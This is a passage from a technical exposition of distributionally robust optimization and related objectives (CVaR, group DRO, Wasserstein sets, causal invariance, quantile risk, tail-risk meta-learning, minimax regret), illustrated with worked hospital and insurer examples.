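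In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should buy if only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf's ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and variance, and such *moment sets* can be very wide. For example, a hospital may know only that its patients' stays have a mean of 10 days and a variance of 100. Under a normal distribution, about 2 percent of patients would stay 30 days or longer. But the moment set also contains a distribution in which 20 percent of patients stay exactly 30 days and everyone else stays exactly 5. A few hundred patient records would rule that distribution out, but the moment set would still contain it. In the 2010s researchers therefore turned to sets of distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data, a distance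 the user can reduce as data accumulate.

### Reweighting cases

The simplest thing an adversary can do is give some cases more weight and others less. Let $r_i$ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the weight of case $i$, with the factors averaging 1. An *f-divergence* set limits the mean of $f(r_i)$ for some convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(r)=r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Since a case consists of an input and its outcome, reweighting can produce both covariate and conditional shifts, but it cannot produce kinds of cases that the source never contains.

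A plain cap on the factors also defines an ambiguity set. In the five-hospital example, each hospital starts with 20 percent of the weight, so under a cap of 2 no hospital may have more than 40 percent. Against predictor A, which has errors of 5 percent in four hospitals and 40 percent in the fifth, the adversary gives the fifth hospital all the weight the cap allows. The worst mean error is then

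$$0.4\times 40+0.6\times 5=19\text{ percent}.$$

Predictor B has an error of 15 percent everywhere, so reweighting doesn't change its error, and B becomes the better choice. With a cap of $c$ between 1 and 5, A's worst mean error is $5+7c$ percent, which equals 15 when $c=10/7$, or about 1.43. At that cap the fifth hospital has $2/7$ of the weight. This is the same threshold as in the average-case comparison, because the two predictors tie at that weight however it is chosen.

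The adversary's best strategy under a cap is to give the worst cases the maximum allowed weight, starting with the highest loss, until no weight is left. A cap of 2 therefore puts all the weight on the worst half of the distribution, and the worst-case risk is the mean loss over that half. More generally, a cap of $1/\alpha$ gives the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, which is called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$.

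To compute it, let $\ell_i$ be the loss on case $i$ of $N$ and $q_i$ the weight the adversary gives that case, which is at most $1/(\alpha N)$. For any number $\eta$,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i \;=\; \eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The right-hand side no longer contains the adversary's weights, so it bounds the worst case for every $\eta$. The bound is exact when $\eta$ is the loss at which the adversary runs out of weight, and so

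$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\}.$$

For predictor A and $\alpha=1/2$, the minimum is at $\eta=5$, where the formula gives $5+35/2.5=19$. The formula turns the game into a single minimization over the model's parameters and one extra number, $\eta$.

A chi-squared set also has a simple solution when its radius $\delta$ is small enough that no weight has to be negative. The worst-case mean is then the ordinary mean plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the losses, so using this set in effect penalizes uneven performance. A's errors have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 14 across the hospitals, so a radius of 0.25 again gives 19 percent.

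Worst-case training takes more computation than ERM because a small random batch of data gives a biased estimate of the worst case. If each batch contains only one hospital, the adversary has nothing to reweight, and the average over batches is A's ordinary mean of 12 percent instead of the worst-case 19. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) shows that for CVaR this bias is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for batches of $n$ cases. For convex losses, the paper proves that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case loss takes on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ gradient computations, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for ERM, and that no algorithm can do much better in general. A cap of 10 therefore requires roughly ten times as many gradient computations, however large the dataset. In the paper's image experiments,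 the bias was already negligible with batches of 10.

### When reweighting changes nothing

The adversary in the hospital example had to reweight whole hospitals, and the result changes if it can reweight individual patients. Across the five hospitals, A is wrong on 12 percent of patients and B on 15 percent. An adversary with a cap of 2 doubles the weight of every patient the predictor gets wrong, which gives a worst-case error of 24 percent for A and 30 percent for B. A now has the lower worst-case error at every cap until both predictors reach 100 percent.

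In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this for f-divergence sets in general. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst-case risk increases with the ordinary risk until it reaches 1. Below 1, the two risks rank classifiers in the same order, so a developer who chooses between models by this worst-case error rate will pick the same one as under ERM's criterion.

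Classifiers usually train on a smoother substitute for the error rate, such as cross-entropy, because the error rate itself is hard to optimize. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a completely flexible model, DRO with such a substitute still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the source distribution. With limited data and a limited model, they prove a weaker result for models with a single numerical output, such as two-class classifiers. Any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ERM can settle if it uses a steeper loss function, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled cases, without making the error rate robust. On all eight datasets they tried, f-divergence DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM.

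The result concerns classification. In regression, the training loss and the evaluation loss are often the same, and a steeper loss can then give real protection, though outliers remain a danger.

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately. They propose letting it reweight only whole groups that the user defines, for example by diagnosis or by the time and place of data collection. To put more weight on A's errors at hospital 5, the adversary must then also put more weight on the 60 percent of patients there about whom A is right. The equivalence with ERM no longer holds, and B does better in the worst case for any cap above 1.43.

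### Group DRO

In the most common version, the adversary may mix the known groups with any weights, however far they are from those in the source. Since the risk of a mixture is a weighted mean of the groups' risks, the adversary maximizes it by putting all the weight on the group with the highest risk. Minimizing the worst-case risk therefore means minimizing the largest group risk, a method known as *group DRO*. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm for group DRO that scales to large neural networks. The algorithm requires a group label for every training example, but the trained model doesn't need group labels to make predictions.

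1. Give each of the $m$ groups a weight $q_g=1/m$, and choose initial parameters $\theta$.
2. Draw a group $g$ at random, then a training case from that group.
3. Compute the loss $\ell$ on this case and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$.
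6. Return to step 2.

The weights act as the adversary. If the predictor stayed fixed at A's error rates and the step size $\eta_q$ were 1, the fifth hospital's weight would rise from 0.20 to about 0.26 after one update for each hospital and to 0.89 after ten updates each. In practice, the predictor improves on a group as the group's weight grows, which slows that growth. For convex losses and parameters averaged over the run, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap to the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Their bound is also proportional to the number of groups. The algorithm takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary training.

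A simpler alternative is to give small groups a larger, fixed weight. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights leads to the group DRO solution, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

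A large neural network can fit every training case perfectly. The mean loss and the maximum loss over groups are then both zero, so ERM and group DRO have the same solutions. The model may still do much worse on new cases from small groups than on those from large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stop training early or penalize large parameters heavily, so that the model can no longer fit every case and reducing the loss on one group can increase it on another. With this change, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points over ERM. They also try adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ cases, where $C$ is a constant the user tunes, to compensate for the greater risk of overfitting small groups. The addition is ten times as large for a group of 100 cases as for a group of 10,000.

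### Moving cases

In a *Wasserstein* set, the adversary changes cases instead of reweighting them. The user specifies a cost $c(z,z_0)$ of changing a case $z_0$ into $z$, often the squared distance between them, and the radius $\rho$ limits the average cost. The adversary can change all cases slightly or a few cases a lot, and it can create cases unlike any in the data.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the budget by a price $\gamma$ for each unit of movement. The adversary then solves a separate problem for each case,

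$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_z\,\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\},$$

and for any price the worst-case risk within the budget is at most $\gamma\rho$ plus the mean of $\phi_\gamma$. The best price makes the two equal.

Suppose we predict hospitals' average stays, which have a mean of 10 days and a variance of 4. Predicting 10 for every hospital gives a mean squared error of 4. Now let an adversary change the stays, with a mean squared change of at most 1. With a penalty of $\gamma=3$ per squared day, the adversary does best by moving each stay 50% farther from 10, so 12 days becomes 13. Then $\phi_\gamma$ is 1.5 times the ordinary loss, and the bound is $3\times 1+1.5\times 4=9$. These changes have a mean square of exactly 1 and give a mean squared error of 9, so the bound is exact.

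In this example, DRO raises the guaranteed error from 4 to 9, but the best prediction is still 10. The hub in Kurtz and van Parys's example did move, because customers had to stay inside the region and the adversary could push them farther in some directions than in others.

At each training step, the algorithm draws a case, moves it by gradient ascent to where the loss minus the penalty for moving it is highest, and then updates the model on the moved case. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. Sinha and colleagues prove convergence if the loss changes smoothly as the case moves and the penalty is high enough. A high penalty allows only small shifts, so they claim only small to moderate robustness. For networks built from the widely used ReLU units, which are not smooth, finding the worst move is computationally intractable in general.

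*Adversarial training* has the same goal with a slightly different set. Instead of an average budget, each input has its own limit, such as a maximum change to every pixel of an image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;\,x+u,\,y)\Big].$$

The label $y$ stays the same, so the user must assume that no permitted change alters the right answer. Developers usually find the perturbation $u$ with one or a few gradient steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that these steps may miss the worst perturbation, in which case the model is trained against a weaker adversary than the formula describes.

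### Interventions as an ambiguity set

Distance from the source distribution describes some shifts poorly. When a hospital changes its prices, every bill changes, perhaps by a large amount, while the patients and their illnesses stay the same. Researchers in causal inference call such a shift an *intervention*, which replaces the mechanism that produces one variable and leaves the others unchanged. The ambiguity set then contains the distributions that result from a class of interventions. According to *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), a predictor based on the causes of $Y$ performs equally well under arbitrarily strong interventions on the inputs, whereas a distance-based set would have to be very large to include the resulting distributions.

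For a small example, imagine an insurer that estimates patients' stays $Y$ from a severity score $X_1$ and the bill $X_2$. Severity affects the stay, and the stay affects the bill:

$$Y=X_1+N,\qquad X_2=Y+E+s,$$

where $N$ and $E$ are independent noise with variance 1, and $s$ is a change in prices that was zero in the training data. Consider predictors of the form $X_1+w(X_2-X_1)$. ERM picks $w=1/2$, because the bill reveals something about the stay that severity does not. The causal predictor ignores the bill and has $w=0$. The mean squared error is $(1-w)^2+w^2+w^2s^2$, which is largest when $s$ is at its limit.

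| Largest price change | Worst-case error, ERM | Worst-case error, causal predictor | Best weight on the bill | Worst-case error at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 25.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If prices may change without limit, only the causal predictor has a finite worst case. For any fixed limit, a predictor that puts some weight on the bill has a better worst case. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies which classes of interventions make the causal predictor optimal. It allows for unobserved variables that affect both $X$ and $Y$, so an intervention on $X$ can also change the distribution of $Y$ given $X$. Some critics consider causal predictors too conservative because real interventions have limited strength.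 Methods such as *anchor regression* are designed to find the best compromise, much like the one in the fourth column of the table. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes the resulting ambiguity set as amplifications of the differences in the training data. If bills varied between the training hospitals, the set would include larger differences of the same kind.

A related theorem requires no causal diagram. Suppose that the distribution of $Y$ given some subset of the inputs is the same in every environment. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves that the mean of $Y$ given that subset minimizes the worst-case squared error over essentially all targets that share this conditional distribution. This is because the adversary can always choose a target in which the other inputs are random noise, so using them there cannot reduce the error and may increase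 it.

When the set of allowed target distributions is more limited, it is harder to decide which stable relationships to use. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using every stable variable does not always minimize the worst-case loss. It proposes estimating the largest loss for each candidate subset and choosing the subset with the smallest estimate.

### What a guarantee covers

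If the target distribution is in the ambiguity set, its risk is at most the maximum over the set, plus an allowance for estimating the risks from a sample. If the target is outside the set, this maximum does not bound its risk. Model A's mean error is at most 19 percent as long as no hospital has more than double its original weight, but it is 40 percent if the model is used only at the fifth hospital.

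Each kind of set has its own blind spots, and making one set larger does not always remove them.

| Ambiguity set | What the adversary may do | Example of a target outside the set |
|---|---|---|
| f-divergence, CVaR | Reweight individual cases | Patients with a disease absent from the source |
| Mixtures of known groups | Reweight whole groups | A new hospital that no mixture of the old ones resembles |
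| Wasserstein | Move cases within an average budget | A change in equipment that alters every image by more than the budget |
| Adversarial training | Change each input up to a limit | A rise in the share of patients who are ill |
| Interventions on $X$ | Replace the mechanisms behind the inputs | A hospital that discharges equally ill patients sooner |

Admitting every possible target would avoid these gaps, but Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* that learning to minimize the worst-case risk over all inputs is generally impossible without seeing every input with its outcome. If a model has not seen the outcome for some input, two rules can agree on all the training data and disagree about that input. Any prediction for it is wrong under one of the rules, and an unrestricted adversary can choose a target that consists of that input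 alone. Causal methods face the same problem. Christiansen and colleagues prove that handling interventions which push the inputs beyond the range of the training data requires strong assumptions about how $Y$ depends on $X$ outside that range, for example that the relationship stays linear. The insurer's table depends on such an assumption because it uses linear equations throughout.

Loukas and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. They admit every target that is diverse enough, measured by its entropy, which must be within $\gamma$ of the entropy of a uniform distribution over all inputs of interest. A target spread evenly over half of those inputs has an entropy gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that uniform training data are optimal for this set. If $r$ is the error rate on uniform data, the worst-case error rate is at most

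$$\min\left\{\frac{\gamma+\log 2}{-\log r},\;\; r+\sqrt{\gamma/2}\right\}.$$

With $r$ at 1 percent and $\gamma$ at 0.69, this comes to about 30 percent. Any guarantee requires $r$ to be below $e^{-\gamma}$, since otherwise the model's errors could cover an entire admissible target. This condition is severe in high dimensions. A target that covers half the range of each of 20 independent features occupies about a millionth of the space, so the error rate on uniform data would have to be below one in a million. The theorem also does not account for any tendency of the model to extend patterns correctly to unfamiliar inputs.

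### Loss in the actual target

A worst-case bound may tell us little about performance on the target that occurs, which Li and colleagues argue earlier theory largely neglected. Many guarantees for Wasserstein DRO concern only the source and use a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This protects against sampling error but not against a shift of fixed size. Other guarantees bound the worst-case loss over the set, but these bounds only get worse as the radius grows, so they cannot show the benefit of a larger radius.

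Li and colleagues instead bound the regret in the actual target for three methods. The third, *robust satisficing*, has no ambiguity set. The user names an acceptable expected loss $\tau$, which exceeds the lowest loss achievable on the source sample by a tolerance $\epsilon$. The method then looks for the decision with the smallest $k$ such that, for every distribution $P$,

$$\text{expected loss under }P\;\le\;\tau+k\cdot d(P,\text{source sample}),$$

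where $d$ is the Wasserstein distance with ordinary distance as the cost. A small $k$ means that the loss grows slowly as the data move away from the source.

Let $D$ be the distance between source and target, and let $L$ be the maximum rate at which any decision's loss can change as the case changes. The bounds below omit terms that are nearly the same for all the methods.

| Method | Part due to the shift | Price of robustness |
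|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L\cdot D$ | 0 |
| DRO with radius $r$ | $L\,\cdot$ distance from the target to the ambiguity set | $\Lambda_r$ |
| Robust satisficing | $k\cdot D$ | $\epsilon$ |

$\Lambda_r$ is the amount by which an adversary with radius $r$ could raise the loss of the decision that is best for the source. As the radius grows, $\Lambda_r$ rises. The set also comes closer to the target, so the first part of the DRO bound falls, reaching zero once the set contains the target. Since $\Lambda_r$ is at most $L\cdot r$, a radius no larger than the shift never makes the sum larger than ERM's. The sum is smaller if the best decision for the source is less sensitive to moved cases than $L$ allows.

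Even if DRO had a smaller regret bound than ERM, the two could still choose the same decision. Li and colleagues give an example in which one chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $|1-xz|$, and $z$ is always 1 in the source. ERM chooses $x=1$, and so does DRO for any radius below 1. If $z$ is 3 in the target, both have a loss of 2. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses $x=0.4$ and has a loss of 0.2. Without a shift, however, its loss is 0.6, while ERM and DRO have a loss of zero.

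Whether DRO or robust satisficing has the better bound depends on what the user knows about the shift. A user who knows its size but not its direction can set the DRO radius to that size. The DRO set then contains the target distribution, and the part of the bound due to the shift vanishes. The bound for robust satisficing keeps a term $k\cdot D$. Since the price of robustness is about the same for both methods, DRO has the better bound in this case.

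A user who knows the direction of the shift may misjudge its size. If the assumed shift is at most a fraction $1-k/L$ of the true one, the bound favors robust satisficing. When $k$ is half of $L$, that means assuming at most half the true distance. Once the assumed shift is at least as large as the true one, DRO again has no loss from the shift itself, but it still gives up some performance to protect against shifts in directions that the user knows to be irrelevant, and the comparison is undecided. If the known direction is the worst one, DRO has the better bound unless the user badly underestimates the shift.

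Li and colleagues first tested this on a vendor who stocks two products, with shortages of the second costing more. They let the adversary shift only the mean demand, because with an unrestricted Wasserstein set DRO gives the same answer as ERM for this loss. Across 500 random directions of a shift of known size, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which overall did worse than ERM. When they fixed the direction and varied the assumed size, robustness helped if demand for the second product rose and hurt if demand for the first rose instead, because it led the vendor to stock more of the second.

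In their larger simulation, ten stores order stock before they know demand. Once demand is known, they can ship goods to one another or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. An initial order costs 5, 10 or 20 per unit, depending on the run. Demand at each store averages 20 in the source and is higher in the target. The planner knows how the increase is distributed across the stores but has to guess its size.

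When the planner guessed too low, both robust methods generally had lower total costs than ERM, because their larger advance orders reduced the need for emergency orders. Robust satisficing did better than DRO when the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high, the ranking depended on the price of an initial order. At 5 per unit, DRO's initial orders were so large that its total cost was substantially higher than that of either alternative. As the price rose, DRO's orders became more cautious, and its total cost could be lower than that of robust satisficing, whose orders kept growing with the guess. But in the most expensive 5 percent of outcomes, robust satisficing generally had lower costs than DRO at all three prices.

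The true increase in these runs averaged about 1.3 units per store, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 7 in each store's demand. The simulation therefore shows how sensitive the robust methods are to a wrong guess about a small shift, but it does not test them on a large one.

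## How the two goals are related, and the objectives between them

Minimizing a mean and minimizing a maximum can lead to the same predictor. The decision theory that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s explains when this happens. Take any *prior*, meaning a set of probabilities $\pi_e$ for the environments. A predictor's mean risk under the prior cannot exceed its largest risk, and therefore

$$\min_f\sum_e \pi_e R_e(f)\;\le\;\min_f\max_e R_e(f).$$

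Under suitable conditions, the two sides are equal for some prior, called the *least favorable prior*. The lowest mean risk any predictor can achieve is highest under this prior. The worst-case predictor is then also a *Bayes rule* for that prior, meaning no other predictor has a lower mean risk under it.

In the five-hospital example, A has the lower mean error when the fifth hospital's probability is below $2/7$. At or above $2/7$, the lowest mean error is B's 15 percent, so every prior that gives the fifth hospital at least that probability is least favorable. B, the worst-case choice, is also the best choice on average under any such prior.

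The result can fail when the user must choose one predictor from a short list. Suppose there are two hospitals and two predictors, each perfect in a different hospital and wrong on 40 percent of patients in the other. Both predictors have a maximum error of 40 percent, but under any prior over the hospitals, the better one has a mean error of at most 20 percent. Tossing a coin for each patient to choose the predictor closes the gap, because the error is then 20 percent in both hospitals. Theorems of this type therefore usually allow random choices, or assume convex losses and a set of predictors that contains every average of its members.

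### Shrinkage as a worst-case rule

In the length-of-stay example, the analyst estimated a new hospital's true average from 25 patients, with a sampling variance of 4 and a population mean of 10 days. Suppose the analyst no longer assumes a variance between hospitals, only that the new hospital's true average lies within $c$ days of 10. Consider estimates of the form $10+w\,(\text{observed average}-10)$. If the true average lies $d$ days from 10, the mean squared error is

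$$4w^2+(1-w)^2d^2,$$

which is largest at $d=c$. The weight that minimizes this maximum is $w=c^2/(c^2+4)$. Bayes shrinkage gives exactly the same weight when the standard deviation between hospitals is $c$.

| Limit $c$ (days) | Weight on the new data | Largest error within the limit | Error 8 days out | Mean error if the true variance is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 17.00 | 2.00 |
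| 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 5.12 | 2.72 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| None | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The first row is the average-case estimator from earlier. It has the lowest mean error over all hospitals if their standard deviation is 2 days, and among linear rules it also has the lowest maximum error over hospitals within 2 days of the mean. In practice, then, the disagreement is about which prior or which set to choose. An analyst who insists on protection for hospitals up to 8 days from the mean acts like a Bayesian who thinks the hospitals' standard deviation is 8 days.

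If the analyst also considers nonlinear rules, the least favorable prior for a limit of 2 days puts half its probability on a true average of 8 days and half on 12. The Bayes rule for this prior has a largest error of about 1.8, compared with 2 for the linear rule. When the new hospital's patients average 16 days, the Bayes rule gives an estimate just under 12, whereas the linear rule gives 13, which the analyst's assumption rules out. Nobody thinks that hospitals come in exactly two types, but a least favorable prior need not describe anyone's beliefs to help find the worst-case rule.

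### Low risk with a stated probability

Eastwood and colleagues keep the meta-distribution $Q$ but ask for low risk in most of the environments drawn from it. Their objective, *quantile risk minimization*, is

$$\min_{f,\,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\{R_e(f)\le t\}\ge\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the predictor's risk is at most $t$ in at least nine out of ten environments. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the worst-case goal, except that environments with zero probability under $Q$ don't count. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ gives the median risk, which matches the average-case goal if the mean and median are equal for every predictor.

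Predictor A's mean error across the five hospitals is 12 percent, and its median error is 5 percent. With $\alpha$ at 0.8 or below, A's quantile is 5 percent and B's is 15, so the quantile objective favors A. Above 0.8, A's quantile rises to 40 percent, its error in the fifth hospital, and the objective favors B. At 0.8, the size of A's error in the fifth hospital has no effect. If A were wrong about every patient there, its mean error would be 24 percent and the average-case goal would favor B, but the quantile objective would still favor A. A quantile objective can therefore give less protection against a severe failure than the mean does.

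Their algorithm estimates the quantile from $m$ training environments:

1. Compute the predictor's mean loss in each environment.
2. Replace each of these $m$ numbers with a normal curve centered on it, and average the curves. By default, the width of each curve is $(4/3m)^{1/5}$ times the standard deviation of the $m$ losses.
3. Find the loss that has a share $\alpha$ of this smoothed distribution below it.
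4. Take a gradient step that lowers this loss, and repeat.

Smoothing allows the estimate to exceed the largest loss in the training environments. With few environments, it can also determine which model the algorithm prefers. If the five hospitals are the training environments, the curves for A have a width of 12 points, and its estimated 80 percent quantile is about 27 percent instead of 5. B's errors have no spread, so its estimate stays at 15. The algorithm would prefer B for any $\alpha$ above about 0.64.

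This problem disappears with enough data. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for all predictors at once, the estimated $\alpha$-quantile is within $\epsilon_1$ of the true quantile at the lower level $\alpha-\epsilon_2$. More cases per environment reduce the error in the risk, $\epsilon_1$, and more environments reduce the error in the probability, $\epsilon_2$. With $\epsilon_2=0.1$, a risk level meant to hold in 90 percent of environments might hold in only 80 percent.

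In the full theorem, the chance that an unlucky sample of environments causes a larger error than $\epsilon$ in the probability, beyond the bias from smoothing, is at most

$$8\,\mathcal{N}\,e^{-m\epsilon^2/64},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many substantially different risk distributions are possible. Even if $\mathcal{N}$ is 1, getting this below 5 percent for $\epsilon=0.1$ takes about 32,000 environments. Like Baxter's figure, this is sufficient and not necessary. For a single predictor fixed in advance, 185 environments are enough to estimate, to within 0.1, the share of environments below every risk level. Choosing among many predictors is what makes the requirement grow.

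The training environments must also be random draws from $Q$. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this rarely holds, for example because hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest training on data from 100 randomly selected US hospitals and deploying the model in all US hospitals, where it should succeed with a probability of about $\alpha$. Hospitals that open later could still differ.

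As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the smoothed estimate puts increasing weight on the spread of the risks, until the algorithm accepts only predictors with equal risk in all environments. In the insurer example, where prices change between hospitals, only the causal predictor has equal risk. That predictor is more cautious than the worst-case goal requires. If prices change by at most 1, the best worst-case predictor still gives the bill a weight of 0.33, while the causal predictor gives it none.

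Eastwood and colleagues prove that, for linear relations and squared error, the limit is the causal predictor if the environments vary enough and the causal predictor has the same risk in all of them. If its risk differs between environments, the limit can be a different predictor. For example, if prices are fixed but length of stay is harder to predict from severity in some hospitals than in others, the only predictor with equal risk in every hospital is the one that relies entirely on the bill.

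### Tail risk in meta-learning

A quantile ignores how bad the failures beyond it are, so other methods average over those failures. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) applies the conditional value at risk to whole tasks, choosing the starting point $\theta$ to minimize the mean loss after adaptation over the worst fraction $s$ of tasks. At $s=1$ this gives ordinary meta-learning, and as $s$ approaches zero it gives the worst case. In the five-hospital example, A and B both average 15 percent over the worst 70 percent of hospitals, so B is the better choice for any smaller fraction.

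In the version based on MAML, the algorithm draws a batch of tasks, adapts to each one, and uses the batch to estimate the loss threshold for the worst fraction $s$ of tasks. It then updates $\theta$ using only the tasks above that threshold, which are the three worst when there are ten tasks and $s=0.3$. An error in the threshold matters more when $s$ is small. If the threshold is off by less than $\delta$, the quantity the algorithm minimizes overstates the true tail risk by less than $\delta(1+s)/s$, which is about $4.3\delta$ for $s=0.3$ and $21\delta$ for $s=0.05$.

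*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a game in which one player selects the hardest tasks and the other then updates the model. Finding the global equilibrium is NP-hard, so the paper analyzes a local one. It also derives a generalization bound for the tail risk and replaces the simple estimate of the mark with more accurate ones.

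Taking a maximum over tasks avoids the need for a fraction. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) minimizes the largest loss after adaptation over the training tasks, which is in effect group DRO with tasks as the groups. If the loss after adaptation is convex, its algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient computations to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, which is the best possible rate.

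The two versions of MAML can learn considerably different starting points. Suppose that the training hospitals have true averages of 9, 9, 10, 10 and 17 days, and that adaptation moves the estimate halfway from $\theta$ to the average of 25 patients. The expected squared error in a hospital with a true average of $\mu$ is then $1+(\theta-\mu)^2/4$. Ordinary MAML settles at the mean, $\theta=11$, where the mean error is 3.3 and the largest is 10. The task-robust version settles at 13, halfway between the extremes, where the mean error is 4.3 and the largest is 5. The most unusual hospital thus strongly influences the starting point for all the others.

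How cautious this method is depends on how tasks are defined. Collins and colleagues allow a task to include many similar learning problems, and they average within each task before taking the maximum. The method is ordinary MAML if all problems belong to one task, and it optimizes for the worst problem if each problem is its own task. Their bound for new tasks covers only mixtures of the training tasks, a limitation group DRO shares with respect to its training groups.

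### A prior inside an ambiguity set

Some methods, known as Bayesian DRO, use a prior but do not fully trust it. They first compute the Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages the candidate distributions according to their probability given the data, and then guard against distributions near it. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, take such a distribution, or one obtained without a prior, as the center $P_c$ of their ambiguity set. The adversary may replace a share $\epsilon$ of it with anything at all, which gives the worst-case risk

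$$(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_c}[\text{loss}]+\epsilon\,\sup\,(\text{loss}).$$

One can read $\epsilon$ as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. If the center gives each of the five hospitals 20 percent probability, A's worst-case error is $12+28\epsilon$ percent, and B is the better choice once $\epsilon$ exceeds 10.7 percent. At that point the fifth hospital's total weight is $2/7$, the same threshold as before.

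For squared error and unbounded outcomes, the supremum is infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore use data to find a region that contains most of the probability, and let the adversary act only inside it. They control the losses outside the region with a separate assumption about the tail. Their method needs 738 cases that were not used to choose the region's shape to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the region contains at least 95 percent of the probability.

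We can compare these objectives directly in the shrinkage example. For any weight $w$, a hospital's error grows with its distance $d$ from the population mean. Each objective therefore only replaces the mean of $d^2$ with another number $V$, and the best weight is $V/(V+4)$, as if $V$ were the variance between hospitals. The true distances below are normally distributed with a variance of 4.

| Objective | $V$ | Weight on the new data |
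|---|---|---|
| Median error ($\alpha=0.5$) | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| Mean error | 4 | 0.50 |
| Contamination with $\epsilon=0.1$, up to 8 days out | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Mean over the worst 30 percent | 10.4 | 0.72 |
| 90 percent quantile ($\alpha=0.9$) | 10.8 | 0.73 |
| Worst case within 8 days | 64 | 0.94 |

Three of the objectives give nearly the same result here. Someone who uses any of them acts like a Bayesian who thinks the hospitals have a standard deviation of about 3.2 days instead of 2. Compared with minimizing the mean, these objectives raise the mean error from 2 to about 2.4 and cut the error 8 days out from 17 to about 7. Minimizing the median is less cautious than minimizing the mean, as the first row shows.

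### Removing unavoidable error

Minimizing the largest regret is another way to address over-caution, without moving toward the average case. Agarwal and Zhang's number-guessing example allowed only two guesses, but allowing any guess $g$ makes it clearer why regret and risk lead to different choices. The risk is then $(g-0.1)^2$ in the steady environment and $(g-0.5)^2+0.25$ in the coin-flip environment, where the 0.25 is noise.

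The largest risk is lowest at $g=0.5$. This guess has a risk of 0.16 in the steady environment and is the best guess for the other environment alone. Regret leaves out the 0.25 of risk that no guess can avoid in that other environment, and the largest regret is lowest at $g=0.3$, where regret is 0.04 in both environments.

Both guesses are Bayes rules. If the coin-flip environment has probability $p$, the best guess on average is $0.1+0.4p$. The worst-case guess is the best one for $p=1$, and the regret guess is the best one for $p=1/2$. Agarwal and Zhang prove a general counterpart of Wald's result, in which the predictor that minimizes the largest regret also minimizes a weighted average of the targets' risks for some set of weights. To find this predictor, their algorithm first trains the best model for each target separately. It then repeatedly trains a model on the weighted data and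 increases the weights of the targets where that model's regret is high. Because it needs a separate model for each target, the algorithm is practical only for a moderate number of targets.

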